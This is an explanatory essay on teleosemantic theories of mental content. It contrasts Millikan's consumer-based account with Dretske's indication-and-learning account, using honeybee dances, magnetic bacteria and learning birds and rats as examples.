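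The encyclopedia describes a clearer answer, which several of Millikan's readers have proposed. The content includes only conditions specific to the representation, meaning that when the representation is absent, the consumer doesn't need them and they don't Normally hold. This excludes oxygen over the meadow, which is there whether or not a bee dances and which bees need for everything they do. It includes nectar at a particular spot, which bees need only when a dance sends them there and which isn't Normally there otherwise. The answer works for conditions that always hold, but it helps less with those that usually hold and sometimes fail, such as the flowers being free of spiders. The same difficulty arises for the frog's signals.

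### From a dance to a place

Different dances mean different places, and a single rule matches each dance to its place. The direction of the nectar is the angle of the dance plus the compass direction of the sun, and the distance is the duration of the waggle run multiplied by a constant. The review *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* reports that duration rises roughly linearly with distance, from under a hundred metres to over a kilometre, but that the slope differs between environments. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that for one hive a second of waggling corresponds to a kilometre.

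At eleven in the morning, the sun is at a bearing of 150 degrees, counted clockwise from north. A forager dances 40 degrees to the right of straight up, and each waggle run lasts 1.5 seconds. The nectar should then be 1,500 metres away at a bearing of 190 degrees, slightly west of south. The table shows how the content changes when only one element changes.

| | Angle from vertical | Waggle run | Sun's bearing | Bearing of nectar | Distance |
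|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dance | 40° | 1.5 s | 150° | 190° | 1,500 m |
| Angle changed | 50° | 1.5 s | 150° | 200° | 1,500 m |
| Duration changed | 40° | 2.0 s | 150° | 190° | 2,000 m |
| Danced later in the day | 40° | 1.5 s | 165° | 205° | 1,500 m |

Ten degrees of extra tilt moves the indicated place by about 260 metres. In the last row, the movements are the same as in the first dance, but the sun has moved, so the content is different. The time and place of a dance are therefore as much a part of the signal as the waggling. To send nestmates to the original flowers at that later hour, a bee would have to dance at 25 degrees.

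Millikan calls such a rule a mapping rule and requires it to be an isomorphism, which here means a one-to-one pairing that preserves structure. In the dance, the structure is rotation. Let *I* be the rule that takes each dance to its place, let *f* turn a dance by ten degrees, and let *g* move a place ten degrees around the hive. Then *I*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*I*(*x*)) for every dance *x*, which means that turning the dance and then finding its place gives the same result as finding the place and then moving it.

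Millikan has said that this correspondence is the basic relation of representing, and that functions serve to explain error. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that functions alone explain representation. Isomorphisms are easy to find. Someone could pair every possible dance with a possible nectar site at random, and the pairing would still be one-to-one. Some operation on the sites, however bizarre, would even match the rotation of the dances. Critics have therefore objected that isomorphism can't be what makes one thing represent another. Shea thinks this objection doesn't undermine Millikan's theory, because the real rule differs from the random one in that bees got food by flying in accordance with it. Mann and Pain similarly insist that the mapping relations in teleosemantics depend on functions, whereas mere covariation in nature does not.

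The rule also gives content to dances that no bee has performed before. Shea imagines that, by chance, no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees. Such a dance would still have a truth condition. But another rule might match the real one for every past dance and assign a different location to a dance at 84 degrees, which raises the question of why selection history fixes one rule rather than the other. A defender can answer that past successes depended on mechanisms that treat all angles alike. Nothing in the bees corresponded to an exception at 84 degrees, so an explanation of those successes would not include one.

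### When the nectar has gone

Suppose a farmer mows the meadow while the forager is flying home. The forager dances at 40 degrees for 1.5 seconds, and her followers find stubble. The mapping rule still assigns the dance the same place, because the rule depends on how earlier dances led bees to food, and the mowing didn't change that. But the dance is false, because the nectar that the followers need to perform their function in the Normal way is no longer there.

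A dying bee might twitch on the comb at an angle of 40 degrees for exactly 1.5 seconds, but the twitch would be meaningless. Selection never favoured any mechanism for making or using such twitches, so no rule applies to them and they can't be wrong about anything.

The forager in the mown meadow made no mistake of her own, but *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* describes an experiment that seems to have led dancers themselves into error. Researchers moved a hive overnight to a village about 4.5 kilometres away, fixed a six-metre tunnel to its entrance, and put a feeder at the far end. For food so close, a bee should perform a round dance, which has no long waggle run. But the marked bees performed 298 waggle dances and only two round dances, with an average of 4.1 waggles per run. Bees judge distance partly by how much scenery streams past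 their eyes, and in a narrow tunnel a lot streams past in a short flight. If the usual mapping rule applies, the dances placed the food much too far away. Nothing was wrong with the bees, but their way of judging distance didn't evolve in tunnels.

### The dance as an instruction

The dance also gets bees to fly to a certain place, and selection favoured it for doing so. Millikan therefore thinks the dance has directive as well as descriptive content, meaning both that there is nectar at that place and that the followers are to go there. She calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* books with a head at each end.

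On Millikan's account, the two kinds of content are fixed differently. Joan's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall cupboard can help her stay dry or work out whether a friend has returned the umbrella. It can help in the way such beliefs are supposed to only if there is an umbrella in the cupboard, so that is its truth condition. A directive state has the function of guiding whatever uses it to produce some result, and that result is its satisfaction condition.

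Desires are purely directive on this account. Selection favoured the systems that form desires and act on them because they sometimes formed desires whose fulfilment would benefit the animal and then brought that fulfilment about. This history determines what a desire is for. Drinking satisfies thirst, for example, because selection favoured thirst for getting animals to drink. Millikan admits that most desires may never be satisfied, and that some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't be. As with the eyeblink reflex, occasional successes are enough to explain why animals have these systems.

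The descriptive and directive contents of a pushmi-pullyu representation can differ. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the descriptive content is that there is food here now, and the directive content is that the chicks are to come and eat. The chicks act directly on the call, without first inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. For this reason Millikan considers pushmi-pullyu representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, and not a combination of the two. Pure beliefs and desires are useful only to an animal that can combine facts with goals, which requires some capacity for inference.

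Millikan thinks people still use the primitive kind of representation. An intention to go to the dentist on Friday guides what a person does that day, and it also gives them a description of Friday to plan around. Someone who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing the family's habits and instructing the child to follow them.

Artiga argues that this view applies too widely. On Millikan's theory, every representation has a consumer whose success depends on some condition, and that condition gives the representation its descriptive content. But every representation also has the function of getting its consumer to do something. If that is enough for directive content, then all representations must be pushmi-pullyu, and the theory rules out pure beliefs and pure desires. The natural reply is that a belief about an umbrella isn't for any particular action. Artiga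 answers that if a state weren't supposed to have any particular effects, there would be no fact about what its consumer needed, so the state wouldn't have a definite descriptive content either.

Millikan has since replied that Artiga misunderstood her. Her umbrella example suggests where Artiga's argument may go wrong. Joan can use her belief to stay dry, to lend the umbrella to a neighbour, or to stop suspecting her friend. None of these is the effect the belief is supposed to have, but all of them require an umbrella in the cupboard, and this shared requirement could fix the content. The drawback is that the content of a belief then depends on other states, because which uses count as successful depends on what Joan wants and infers. In her dispute with Dennett, Millikan argued that this kind of dependence doesn't arise in natural selection, but it may be harder to avoid in an account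 of human belief.

### Do bees really use the dance?

On Millikan's theory, the dance represents where food is only if ancestral followers found food *by* responding to the dance's angle and duration. Some researchers doubted that bees use the dance this way, because followers took longer to reach the food than a direct flight would take and so might have found it by smell. If ancestral followers had always found food by smell, the correspondence between dances and places would have played no part in their success, and on Millikan's theory dances wouldn't be about places.

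In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) tested this by tracking recruited bees with radar. The bees flew most of the way and then began to search, which explained the delay. On average they got within 18 feet (about 5.5 metres) of the food before searching, as Schirber reports in *Dancing Bees Speak in Code*, and they corrected for a considerable crosswind. In a second experiment, the team caught recruits as they left the hive and released them up to 250 metres away. According to *Bees equipped with radar solve waggle dance controversy* (2005), a release from Rothamsted Research, these bees flew in the direction that would have led to the food if nobody had moved them. They couldn't have been following a scent, because there was no food where they were going.

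The displaced bees also show that a signal can be true even when the behaviour it guides fails. The dance they had followed was true, since the food was where the dance indicated. Their flights failed because another Normal condition was missing, namely that followers set out from the hive.

Later experiments suggest that recruited bees do more than follow a course. The review *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* describes a study in which the food was 388 metres from the hive and recruits were released at five sites elsewhere. Their first flights differed greatly between sites, and they then searched towards the real location of the food. After analysing several hundred flights, the researchers concluded that recruits combine the course from the dance with their own memory of the landscape. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape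 structures*, found that recruits even expect landmarks that the dancer had passed on the way.

A dance could be about a course or a place. The difference hardly ever mattered to ancestral followers, because a bee that flies the right course from the hive arrives at the right place. The pushmi-pullyu account allows a dance to be about both, describing the place and directing the flight. Millikan had already considered that a dance might make followers mark the nectar on an inner map. She held that the mark would itself be a pushmi-pullyu representation as long as bees use it only for flying to the nectar. Bees that find their way to the food from unfamiliar starting points use the mark more cleverly, but they still use it to fly to the nectar.

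The experiments also bear on how precise the content is. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) forced bees to leave through tunnels that led them off course. When the bees came out, they turned at once towards the food. As a group they aimed correctly, but individual bees scattered considerably around the right direction, and the researchers conclude that the dance gives only an approximate location. If a dance meant one exact point, nearly every dance would be false. But followers search when they arrive, so they succeeded because the nectar was near enough to find by searching. On Millikan's principles, then, the content should be a rough area with vague edges.

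### Bees raised without experienced dancers

Von Frisch believed that instinct governs most of what bees do, and biologists long regarded the dance as wholly innate. *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that complicates this view. The team set up ten colonies of 2,800 bees each. In five, every worker was one day old at the start, so the first bees to dance had never had a dancer to follow. The other five had workers of all ages. Each colony included 200 marked young bees. The team trained foragers to visit a feeder 150 metres away. They filmed the first dances of five bees per colony, when the bees were nine or ten days old, and filmed the same bees again twenty days later.

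The bees without teachers danced, but their waggle runs varied more in angle within a single dance, their dances were more disordered, and they signalled distances that were too long. By the second filming the angles and the order had improved but the distances hadn't, and the researchers conclude that a bee's distance coding is set for life. They note that age, practice, or following other dancers could each explain the improvement. The colonies without teachers also had no older bees at all, which could have affected the young in ways other than leaving them without experienced dancers to follow.

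If the result holds up, an accurate dance depends on both genes and learning, but learning may not be a separate source of the dance's function. Natural selection may have favoured a mechanism that bees tune by following other dancers, as it favoured skin that adjusts a chameleon's colour to its background. The tuned dance would then have a derived function, and the only selection involved would be natural selection. For learning to add a function of its own, a way of dancing would have to persist in a colony *because* it brought bees to food. One of the researchers, Ken Tan, suggested something close to this when the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) announced the work. He said that experienced dancers may pass on a distance code that suits the local scenery, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

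The same dance can have different contents under the two possibilities. Suppose that bees in a colony without teachers spend their lives waggling for 1.5 seconds when food is one kilometre away. If the species' evolutionary past fixes the mapping rule, their dances are always false. But if followers in that colony learned to fly one kilometre in response, the colony would have its own rule, under which the dances would be true. To tell which is the case, one would need to know where the followers fly.

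Mixed colonies raise the same question. Asian honeybees waggle for longer than European ones to indicate the same distance, yet when researchers housed the two species together, the Asian bees could use European dances to find food. *East Learns from West* suggests social learning as a possible explanation but leaves testing it to later experiments. If so, these bees evolved one rule for reading dances and learned another. Millikan's theory allows this, but the signal's history then includes both evolution and learning, and a theorist who wants to say what a particular dance means must say which part of that history explains the followers' success.

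### Does the theory find representation in too many places?

Millikan's requirements for representation are easy to meet. Artiga gives the example of red-backed salamanders, which look for food less when the water around them smells of snakes. One mechanism detects the smell and produces an internal signal, and a second mechanism responds to the signal by reducing foraging. On Millikan's account, the signal represents that a predator is near because both mechanisms have the right kind of history. Much the same reasoning would apply to bacteria that swim away from poisons.

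Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), considers this a reason to reject such theories. He thinks the salamander's signal merely registers a stimulus. Biologists can explain everything the animal does by saying what the signal responds to and how the response helps the animal survive, and calling the signal true or false adds nothing. Burge also objects that selection favours usefulness, which isn't the same as accuracy. He argues that genuine perception requires perceptual constancies, which are capacities to keep track of a feature of the world while sensory stimulation changes. For example, when you watch a friend walk away, you see their height as constant although their image on your retina shrinks. Burge thinks some insects, including bees, have such capacities, so the dispute is mainly about simpler creatures.

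Defenders have replied in three ways. Artiga, in *Liberal Representationalism* (2016), accepts that very simple organisms have representations and denies that this is a problem. Teleosemantics usually aims to discover what representation really is, as chemistry discovered what water is, and everyday opinion about which animals have it counts for little against a successful theory. Peter Schulte (2015) concedes more. He agrees that constancies distinguish perception from mere registration, but argues that a teleosemantic theory can include them as a further requirement, so Burge's point counts against only some versions of the approach. Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), looks at what attributing content explains. He concentrates on systems that achieve the same outcome in varied circumstances by using internal states that bear useful relations to the world. In such systems,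 correct representation helps explain why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails.

Burge's complaint seems strongest for the salamander. Saying that its signal is false when there is no snake adds little to saying that the animal has gone hungry needlessly. The dance is a better case for Millikan. Bees that follow it can reach indefinitely many places, including some that no bee has danced about before, and a single rule pairing dances with places explains all these successes. Without the rule, one could still describe how each of the dancer's movements affected each follower, but it would be hard to say what the successful flights had in common.

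## A magnetic bacterium and a learning bird: Dretske's account

Millikan works out a signal's meaning from what its users needed in order to succeed, whereas Dretske begins with what anyone could learn from the signal, whether or not they use it. One of his best-known examples is a water-dwelling bacterium with tiny magnetic crystals, called magnetosomes, that turn it like a compass needle, so it swims along the lines of the Earth's magnetic field. These lines slope over most of the globe, and following them leads the bacterium down to the mud, as Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) reported. The mud contains little or no oxygen, which can harm the bacterium at higher concentrations. But if someone holds a bar magnet near the water, the bacterium may swim upwards and die.

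This seems like a mistake. If it is one, it doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, unlike the errors of Dennett's coin detector, because nobody built the bacterium or uses it for anything. Dretske was looking for a case like this, which he called "nature's way of making a mistake", but he ended up doubting that he had found one.

### Signs that cannot be false

In a dry region, an unusually wide ring in a tree trunk is a sign that the tree grew fast that year, and also that a lot of rain fell. Dretske calls this relation indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his definition in two parts. An event of type R indicates that a state of affairs C obtains if and only if

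1. C does in fact obtain, and
2. given that R has occurred, and assuming certain background conditions, the probability of C is one.

In Dretske's neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, because the bell wouldn't ring otherwise. In a neighbourhood where animals often press the buttons, the bell doesn't indicate a visitor, even when there is one.

A sign can indicate something without anyone noticing it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes information as perfectly objective because it depends only on lawful connections between a signal and its source. His original definition, however, mentioned what the receiver already knew. Knowledge is itself a mental state with content, so he had to replace it with background conditions before he could use indication to explain content.

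Indication can't be false. If the ringing indicates a visitor, there is a visitor. If the button has jammed, the ringing doesn't indicate a visitor at all. But Joan can believe that there is a visitor when there isn't, so a belief can't simply be a state that indicates something.

Dretske's solution was to define a representation as a state with the *function* of indicating something. Many thermostats contain a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms up. Its curve indicates the room's temperature, and the designer put the strip there for that purpose. If someone holds a match to the strip, the curve no longer indicates the room's temperature. But it still has the function of doing so, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping, so it misrepresents the temperature.

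This account depends heavily on background conditions. The strip is a guaranteed indicator of the room's temperature only if nobody is holding a match to it. If a theorist could add a condition to exclude every exception, almost anything could be made to indicate almost anything. Fodor, among others, found difficulties here.

### Mud or magnetic north?

The pull on a bacterium's magnetosomes normally indicates which direction has less oxygen. If their function is to indicate this, then near a bar magnet they misrepresent where the oxygen-poor mud is. But the magnetosomes indicate the mud only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske saw that one could equally well say that their function is to indicate local magnetic north. On that reading, they misrepresent nothing near the bar magnet, because the magnet changes the local field and they line up with it correctly.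 The bacterium dies because local north and the mud are no longer in the same direction.

This difficulty arises for perception in general. When you see a chair, you represent a solid object and not the light it reflects or the activity in your retinas. Philosophers call the chair distal, because it is out in the world, and the light and retinal activity proximal, because they are nearer to the brain. Your visual system responds to the chair by responding to the proximal items, so if selection favoured the system for indicating chairs, it also favoured the system for indicating the proximal items.

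A second sense wouldn't help. Suppose the bacterium could also find the mud by detecting darkness. Its internal state would then no longer mean "magnetic north", since darkness would produce it too. But the state could still mean "magnetic north or reduced light", and a bar magnet wouldn't make that false either. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* quotes Dretske's conclusion that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

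### What microbiologists have found since

Real magnetic bacteria are more complicated than the one in the example. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, studied a freshwater species, *Magnetospirillum gryphiswaldense*. It gathers where there are 2 to 4 micromoles of oxygen per litre, compared with 216 at the surface, rather than in water with no oxygen. It also responds to oxygen directly. Mutants without magnetosomes still gathered in a band at a suitable depth. In earlier tests without oxygen, normal cells swam towards the opposite magnetic pole from usual, then turned round as soon as researchers let oxygen in. The magnetosomes seem to give the cell a line to swim along, while the oxygen level helps to determine which way it goes.

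Most of these bacteria seek magnetic north in the Northern Hemisphere and south in the Southern Hemisphere, which takes them down, but some seek the opposite pole. Near the magnetic equator, where the field lines are level, the two types are about equally common. *Isolation, cultivation and genomic analysis of magnetosome biomineralization genes* mentions reports of both types in both hemispheres, and even the cultures that Weigel and Pfeiffer grew to favour one type always contained some of the other.

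Swimming the wrong way harms the bacteria. In an experiment in *Magneto-Chemotaxis in Sediment*, researchers exposed bacteria in sediment to an upward-pointing field like that of the Southern Hemisphere. After 14 days they could detect hardly any north-seeking cells. Weigel and Pfeiffer grew cultures for at least ten generations in artificial fields, some pointing one way and some the other. They then let the cells swim in narrow glass tubes with oxygen entering at one end. The cells gathered in a band at their preferred oxygen level, and the band's peak density was up to four times as high when the field suited the direction most of the culture tended to swim.

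These results support the usual view that the magnetic response is useful because it guides cells down to water with less oxygen, though *Flagella and Swimming Behavior of Marine Magnetotactic Bacteria* still describes this as a hypothesis. They also show that heading north has no value in itself, since reversing the field reverses which cells do well. But Dretske's problem remains, because the successful cells still used the local field to reach the right oxygen level, and so their magnetosomes still helped them by indicating the field. The experiments leave open whether a cell's alignment means "less oxygen this way", which would make a north-seeking cell in southern mud nearly always wrong, or "north is this way", which would make it nearly always right.

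Some real bacteria also have something like Dretske's imaginary light sensor. Weigel and Pfeiffer noticed that their bacteria respond to light, and that this response doesn't depend on magnetism and works together with their response to oxygen. By Dretske's reasoning, however, extra senses make no difference as long as an animal's set of cues is fixed.

### Learning new cues

In his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation", Dretske argued that an animal avoids the problem if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Garson illustrates this with a kangaroo rat, a small desert rodent. It has an internal state, R, that occurs when it sees or hears a rattlesnake. R isn't about the snake-shaped pattern on the rat's retinas or about the rattling sound, because either one can produce R without the other. R could still mean "this pattern or that sound". But suppose the rat smells something whenever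 a snake is near, and the smell also comes to produce R. Later the rat may learn a fourth cue and a fifth. The list of proximal causes keeps changing, while the connection with snakes stays the same. Dretske concludes that the only content R has throughout is that there is a snake.

At any one moment, though, the rat's list of cues is finite, so one could say that R means whatever is on the current list and that its meaning changes each time the rat learns something. Dretske seems to have preferred the content that doesn't change. Garson thinks he should have said something stronger. If content follows function, what matters is that the mechanism behind R is supposed to respond to whatever cues the rat's learning picks out. Its function isn't tied to this particular set of patterns, sounds and smells, since other members of the species have learned different ones.

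Barry Loewer and Dennett objected to the repair in 1987, and Neander did so later. One could object that even if no list of the rat's current cues will do, the set of every cue it could ever learn doesn't change as it learns. If R's function were to indicate that some member of this set is present, R could never be wrong about snakes. A similar objection applies to Garson's wording, because "a cue that learning has picked out" also describes something proximal. A defender would have to say that such cues matter only because they go with snakes. That is plausible, but if it works, it seems to work just as well for an animal that can't learn. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that appealing to learning doesn't guarantee that misrepresentation is possible.

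The repair also excludes too much. If determinate content requires the ability to learn new cues, then innate senses without that ability have no determinate content, however well they work.

Schulte proposed an alternative in 2018, based on the perceptual constancies that Burge emphasised. If you see a ball's size as constant while it rolls away, your perceptual state has many different retinal causes but only one distal cause. Someone could again insist that the state is about the long list of retinal patterns, so Schulte adds that a state is about its most natural cause, meaning the one least like a list. If several causes are equally natural, the state is about the nearest one.

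Garson prefers Dretske's solution. He argues that constancies are just one way for many inputs to produce a single state, and that Schulte gives no reason to require them. He also thinks the rule against lists is ad hoc, whereas Dretske only points out that some animals can learn new cues. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that these criticisms are mistaken and that the alternative faces two fundamental problems, one empirical and the other about changing response functions.

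Dretske's repair seems more promising for a thought about snakes, which almost anything might prompt, than for what we see. Seeing a ball as a certain size is an ordinary case of distal content, but there is little reason to think a person could learn to have that visual experience in response to a smell. There is also a problem if learning can create functions, as most teleosemanticists believe. Learning that a smell goes with snakes may then give the rat's mechanism a new function of responding to that smell, and the list of stimuli that Dretske hoped to get rid of would be part of the function after all.

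### The bird and the butterfly

In his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske no longer seems to require learning for all determinate content, but he maintains that a state needs a history of learning to have the kind of content that explains what an animal does. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, discusses one of Dretske's examples, a bird that quickly learns to avoid monarch butterflies after eating one. Monarchs store a noxious substance from the plants they feed on.

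Before the bird has eaten a monarch, the sight of one already puts its brain into some state, C. If nothing else in the area looks like a monarch, C indicates that a monarch is present, though it doesn't yet make the bird keep away. The bird eats the butterfly and gets sick. After one or more such meals, C starts to cause the bird to turn away (movement M). Learning has connected C to M *because* C indicates monarchs. If C had occurred just as often without a monarch present, turning away would have done the bird no good and the connection wouldn't have formed.

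Dretske says that learning "recruits" C as a cause of M. This gives C the function of indicating monarchs, and so C comes to represent them. He counts the result as a belief, or at least a primitive one. If the bird later turns away from a paper monarch, its belief is false.

In experiments in the 1960s, Lincoln Brower and his colleagues fed monarchs to captive blue jays. Jays that vomited after eating a monarch raised on poisonous milkweed later refused monarchs on sight, although monarchs raised on cabbage were harmless. Suppose an experienced jay refuses one of these harmless monarchs. If C means "monarch", the jay is right about what it sees and has only missed a meal, but if C means "butterfly that will make me sick", the jay is mistaken. The second content seems to better explain why the jay learned to refuse monarchs. But if some of the monarchs it saw while learning were harmless,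 C never guaranteed a poisonous one, so it didn't indicate one.

Stich raises a related problem about viceroys, butterflies that resemble monarchs. He treats them as harmless mimics, as biologists generally did at the time, though later research found that they can taste bad too. If a bird learns where there are no viceroys, C indicates monarchs. If it learns where both are common and it can't tell them apart, C indicates only that there is a monarch or a viceroy. The problem arises for a species of bird that lives across a whole state, with many viceroys at one end and gradually fewer toward the other, where there are none. Stich sees no principled way to say where C stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating "monarch". When a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, it may be unclear whether the bird has made a mistake.

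Dretske's account has trouble even at the two ends of the state. Where viceroys are common, the bird's belief can't be false of a viceroy, because its content came to include viceroys while the bird was learning about monarchs. Yet this is where one would most expect the bird to mistake a viceroy for a monarch. Where there are no viceroys, the belief could be false of one, but only if it turned up after the bird had finished learning. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories which base content on an animal's past, including Dretske's, face a persistent tension between giving states determinate contents and allowing them to be wrong.

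Stich also doubts that functions can narrow content down enough. A rat in a Skinner box, a cage where it can earn food by pressing a bar, learns to press when a light comes on. The experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and also closes a second switch, which connects the bar to the food supply. The rat's internal state then indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Pressing brought the rat food because the second switch was closed, and the light did nothing to produce the food. So the light may not be what best explains why learning connected the state to pressing, even though it seems natural to say that the state represents the light.

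### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske had a further reason for tying content to learning. Suppose Joan goes to the kitchen because she wants tea and believes there is milk in the fridge. She also goes because electrical impulses from her nervous system make her muscles contract. If a complete account of her nerves and muscles would explain every movement she makes, it isn't obvious what her belief adds to the explanation. The electrical properties of a brain state can move a leg, but it is hard to see how the state's being *about milk* could help move it.

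Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain Dretske's answer with the example of a friend's garage door that opens when the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and the current starts the motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that set off the process. One could also ask why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke on his guests. Whatever made him wire it this way is the structuring cause. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

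Dretske applies the distinction to behaviour, which he defines as the process of an internal state (C) causing a movement (M). If you lift a rat's paw, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything, because the cause is outside it. So to explain why a bird turns away from a monarch, we have to explain why C causes M. Light from the butterfly triggers the process, and biology can describe every step from the eye to the wings. But C causes turning away, and not pecking or singing, because C indicated monarchs while the bird was learning, and that fact shaped the bird's brain. On Dretske's view, meaning explains behaviour as a structuring cause, so it doesn't compete with the biological account of how the movement came about.

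This is why Dretske thinks learning is so important. A bird that avoided monarchs from birth would do so because of its genes. Those genes may be common because similar states in its ancestors indicated monarchs, but what the bird's own states indicated would have played no part in wiring its brain. In a bird that learns, what its own states indicate changes what those states cause it to do.

Lockery and Stich find that this picture fits what neuroscientists knew in 1989. Some brain states vary with features of the environment, and artificially stimulating certain places in the brain and spinal cord produces twitches, scratches and blinks. Much less was known about how learning through reward connects the two. They conclude that Dretske's notion of representation could be useful in animal psychology but is a poor model of human thought.

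Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, offers one reason to agree with them about human thought. Suppose Joan believes a colleague has insulted her. She might return the insult, plan revenge, or do nothing, depending on her temperament and what else she believes and wants. There is no single movement M that learning could have connected to this belief. Dretske might reply that learning recruits the belief for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on her other mental states. But Ludwig doubts that simple reinforcement, which strengthens a link between one state and one movement, could produce such a role.

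Ludwig has another objection, which applies even to the bird. C represents monarchs only once learning has recruited it to cause M, so the fact that it represents monarchs can't explain why it came to cause M. C came to cause M because it *indicated* monarchs, and indicating something isn't the same as representing it.

A defender could say that the content points to the real cause. Calling a red mark on your arm a mosquito bite helps explain why the mark is there, because it describes the mark in terms of what produced it. Saying that the bird turned away because it took the butterfly for a monarch might help in a similar way, by telling us what kind of history led to the movement. Ludwig finds this reply implausible and asks why we don't just mention the earlier indication. Dretske may be able to accept this, since what C indicated did shape what the bird does. But it is a more modest result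 than he promised, because the content of the bird's present belief still doesn't cause anything.

### What a creature wants

A trained rat that has just eaten its fill may ignore the bar when the light comes on. To explain why a hungry rat presses it, we need to know what the rat wants as well as what it believes. As Ludwig briefly describes the account, Dretske identifies a "pure desire" for a result R with an animal's tendency to link an indicator to a movement when the movement leads to R. So the rat wants food because it is in a condition in which getting food strengthens whatever behaviour produced it. The rat's belief and desire explain different parts of what it learned. It presses the bar when the light is on because of what its internal state indicated, and it presses the bar at all because doing so produced something it wanted.

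Desires that depend on beliefs would need a further explanation. Joan may want to find her umbrella only because she thinks it will keep her dry, even if finding umbrellas has never reinforced any of her behavior.

Rewards usually come with side effects, so does Dretske's account imply that animals want those too? If a food dispenser clicks each time it delivers a pellet, pressing the bar regularly produces both clicks and food, but we can separate them to find out which strengthens the behaviour. If rats learn to press a silent bar that delivers food, but not one that only clicks, then on Dretske's account they want food and not clicks. This seems right, and it shows that the account doesn't treat every regular result of a rewarded action as something the animal wants. After enough pairings, however, a click can become rewarding in itself. The account would then imply that the rat has also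 come to want clicks, which is odd but not absurd, since people come to enjoy sounds that they associate with food.

A human case is harder for Dretske's account. Suppose Joan visits a café every morning and sincerely says she goes there to read the newspapers. In fact the caffeine keeps her coming back, and when the café switches to decaf without telling its customers, she gradually visits less, although the newspapers are still there. On Dretske's account, she had a pure desire for caffeine, even if she had never heard of it. That reasonably describes a craving, but if a friend had offered her a caffeine tablet, she might honestly have said she didn't want it. Her plans and her answers to questions reveal a different kind of wanting from her café habit, and the account doesn't obviously cover it.

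It is also unclear how far out into the world the content of a pure desire reaches. Ludwig points out that the process which builds the links is sensitive only to proximal stimuli, such as a taste or changes in the rat's gut and blood, and not to food as such. So one could say that the rat wants food, or certain sensations, or even a certain event in its brain. The bacterium raised the same problem, but Dretske's repair for beliefs doesn't obviously carry over to desires, because an animal can learn new ways of getting food without acquiring any new ways for food to be rewarding.

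The account handles some innate desires well. A newborn mammal can want milk before it has learned anything, because milk would already strengthen whatever movements brought it. So the content of a pure desire depends on what *would* reinforce the animal's behaviour now, not on the animal's past, whereas the content of a belief depends on what learning has already done. Only Dretske's account of belief is historical, although philosophers usually apply that label to his whole theory.

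Other innate goals fit Dretske's account less well. A Pacific salmon swims up a river, spawns once and dies, so spawning can't strengthen the behaviour that led to it. Dretske's account therefore gives us no reason to say that the salmon wants to spawn. Millikan's does, provided that some state in the fish guides its journey, because selection favoured such states for getting earlier salmon to their spawning grounds. People also have goals whose fulfilment can't reward them. Someone may want her grandchildren to flourish long after she is dead. Dretske would have to build her desire out of simpler ones and her beliefs about the future, while Millikan can say that selection favoured our general ability to form new desires and act on them.

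### Where Dretske and Millikan differ

Both philosophers explain misrepresentation in terms of a state having a function that it isn't performing, or whose normal conditions don't hold. But Dretske requires that function to be indicating something, whereas Millikan asks what the systems that use the representation needed in order to do their job. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes, points out that the magnetic field, not the oxygen, determines which way the magnetosomes point, so on an informational approach they seem to indicate north. The bacterium benefits from them, though, because they take it away from oxygen-rich water, not because it needs to go north. On Millikan's theory, then, the bacterium near the bar magnet does misrepresent where the oxygen is low, and it doesn't have to be able to learn.

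Millikan therefore has an easier answer to the problem of distal content. If content depends on what made the behaviour successful, it usually excludes proximal items such as patterns of light, because a salmon can't spawn in one and a bird can't be poisoned by one. The disadvantage is that a state may then represent something the animal can't respond to. The way magnetosomes turn in a field, for example, doesn't depend on how much oxygen there is. A defender of Dretske could say that Millikan has described why the bacterium benefits from its magnetosomes rather than what they indicate.

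They also disagree about inherited behaviour. Millikan sees no important difference between a bird that has learned to avoid monarchs and one whose ancestors were selected for avoiding them, since both have a state whose content comes from how such states guided successful behaviour. For Dretske, both birds may represent monarchs, but only the learner avoids them *because* of what its state means. If he is right, a honeybee's dance may show other bees where the nectar is even though its meaning does not explain why any particular bee flies there. Dretske explains more clearly than Millikan how an individual's thoughts affect its own behaviour, though Ludwig's objection, if it succeeds, removes much of that advantage.

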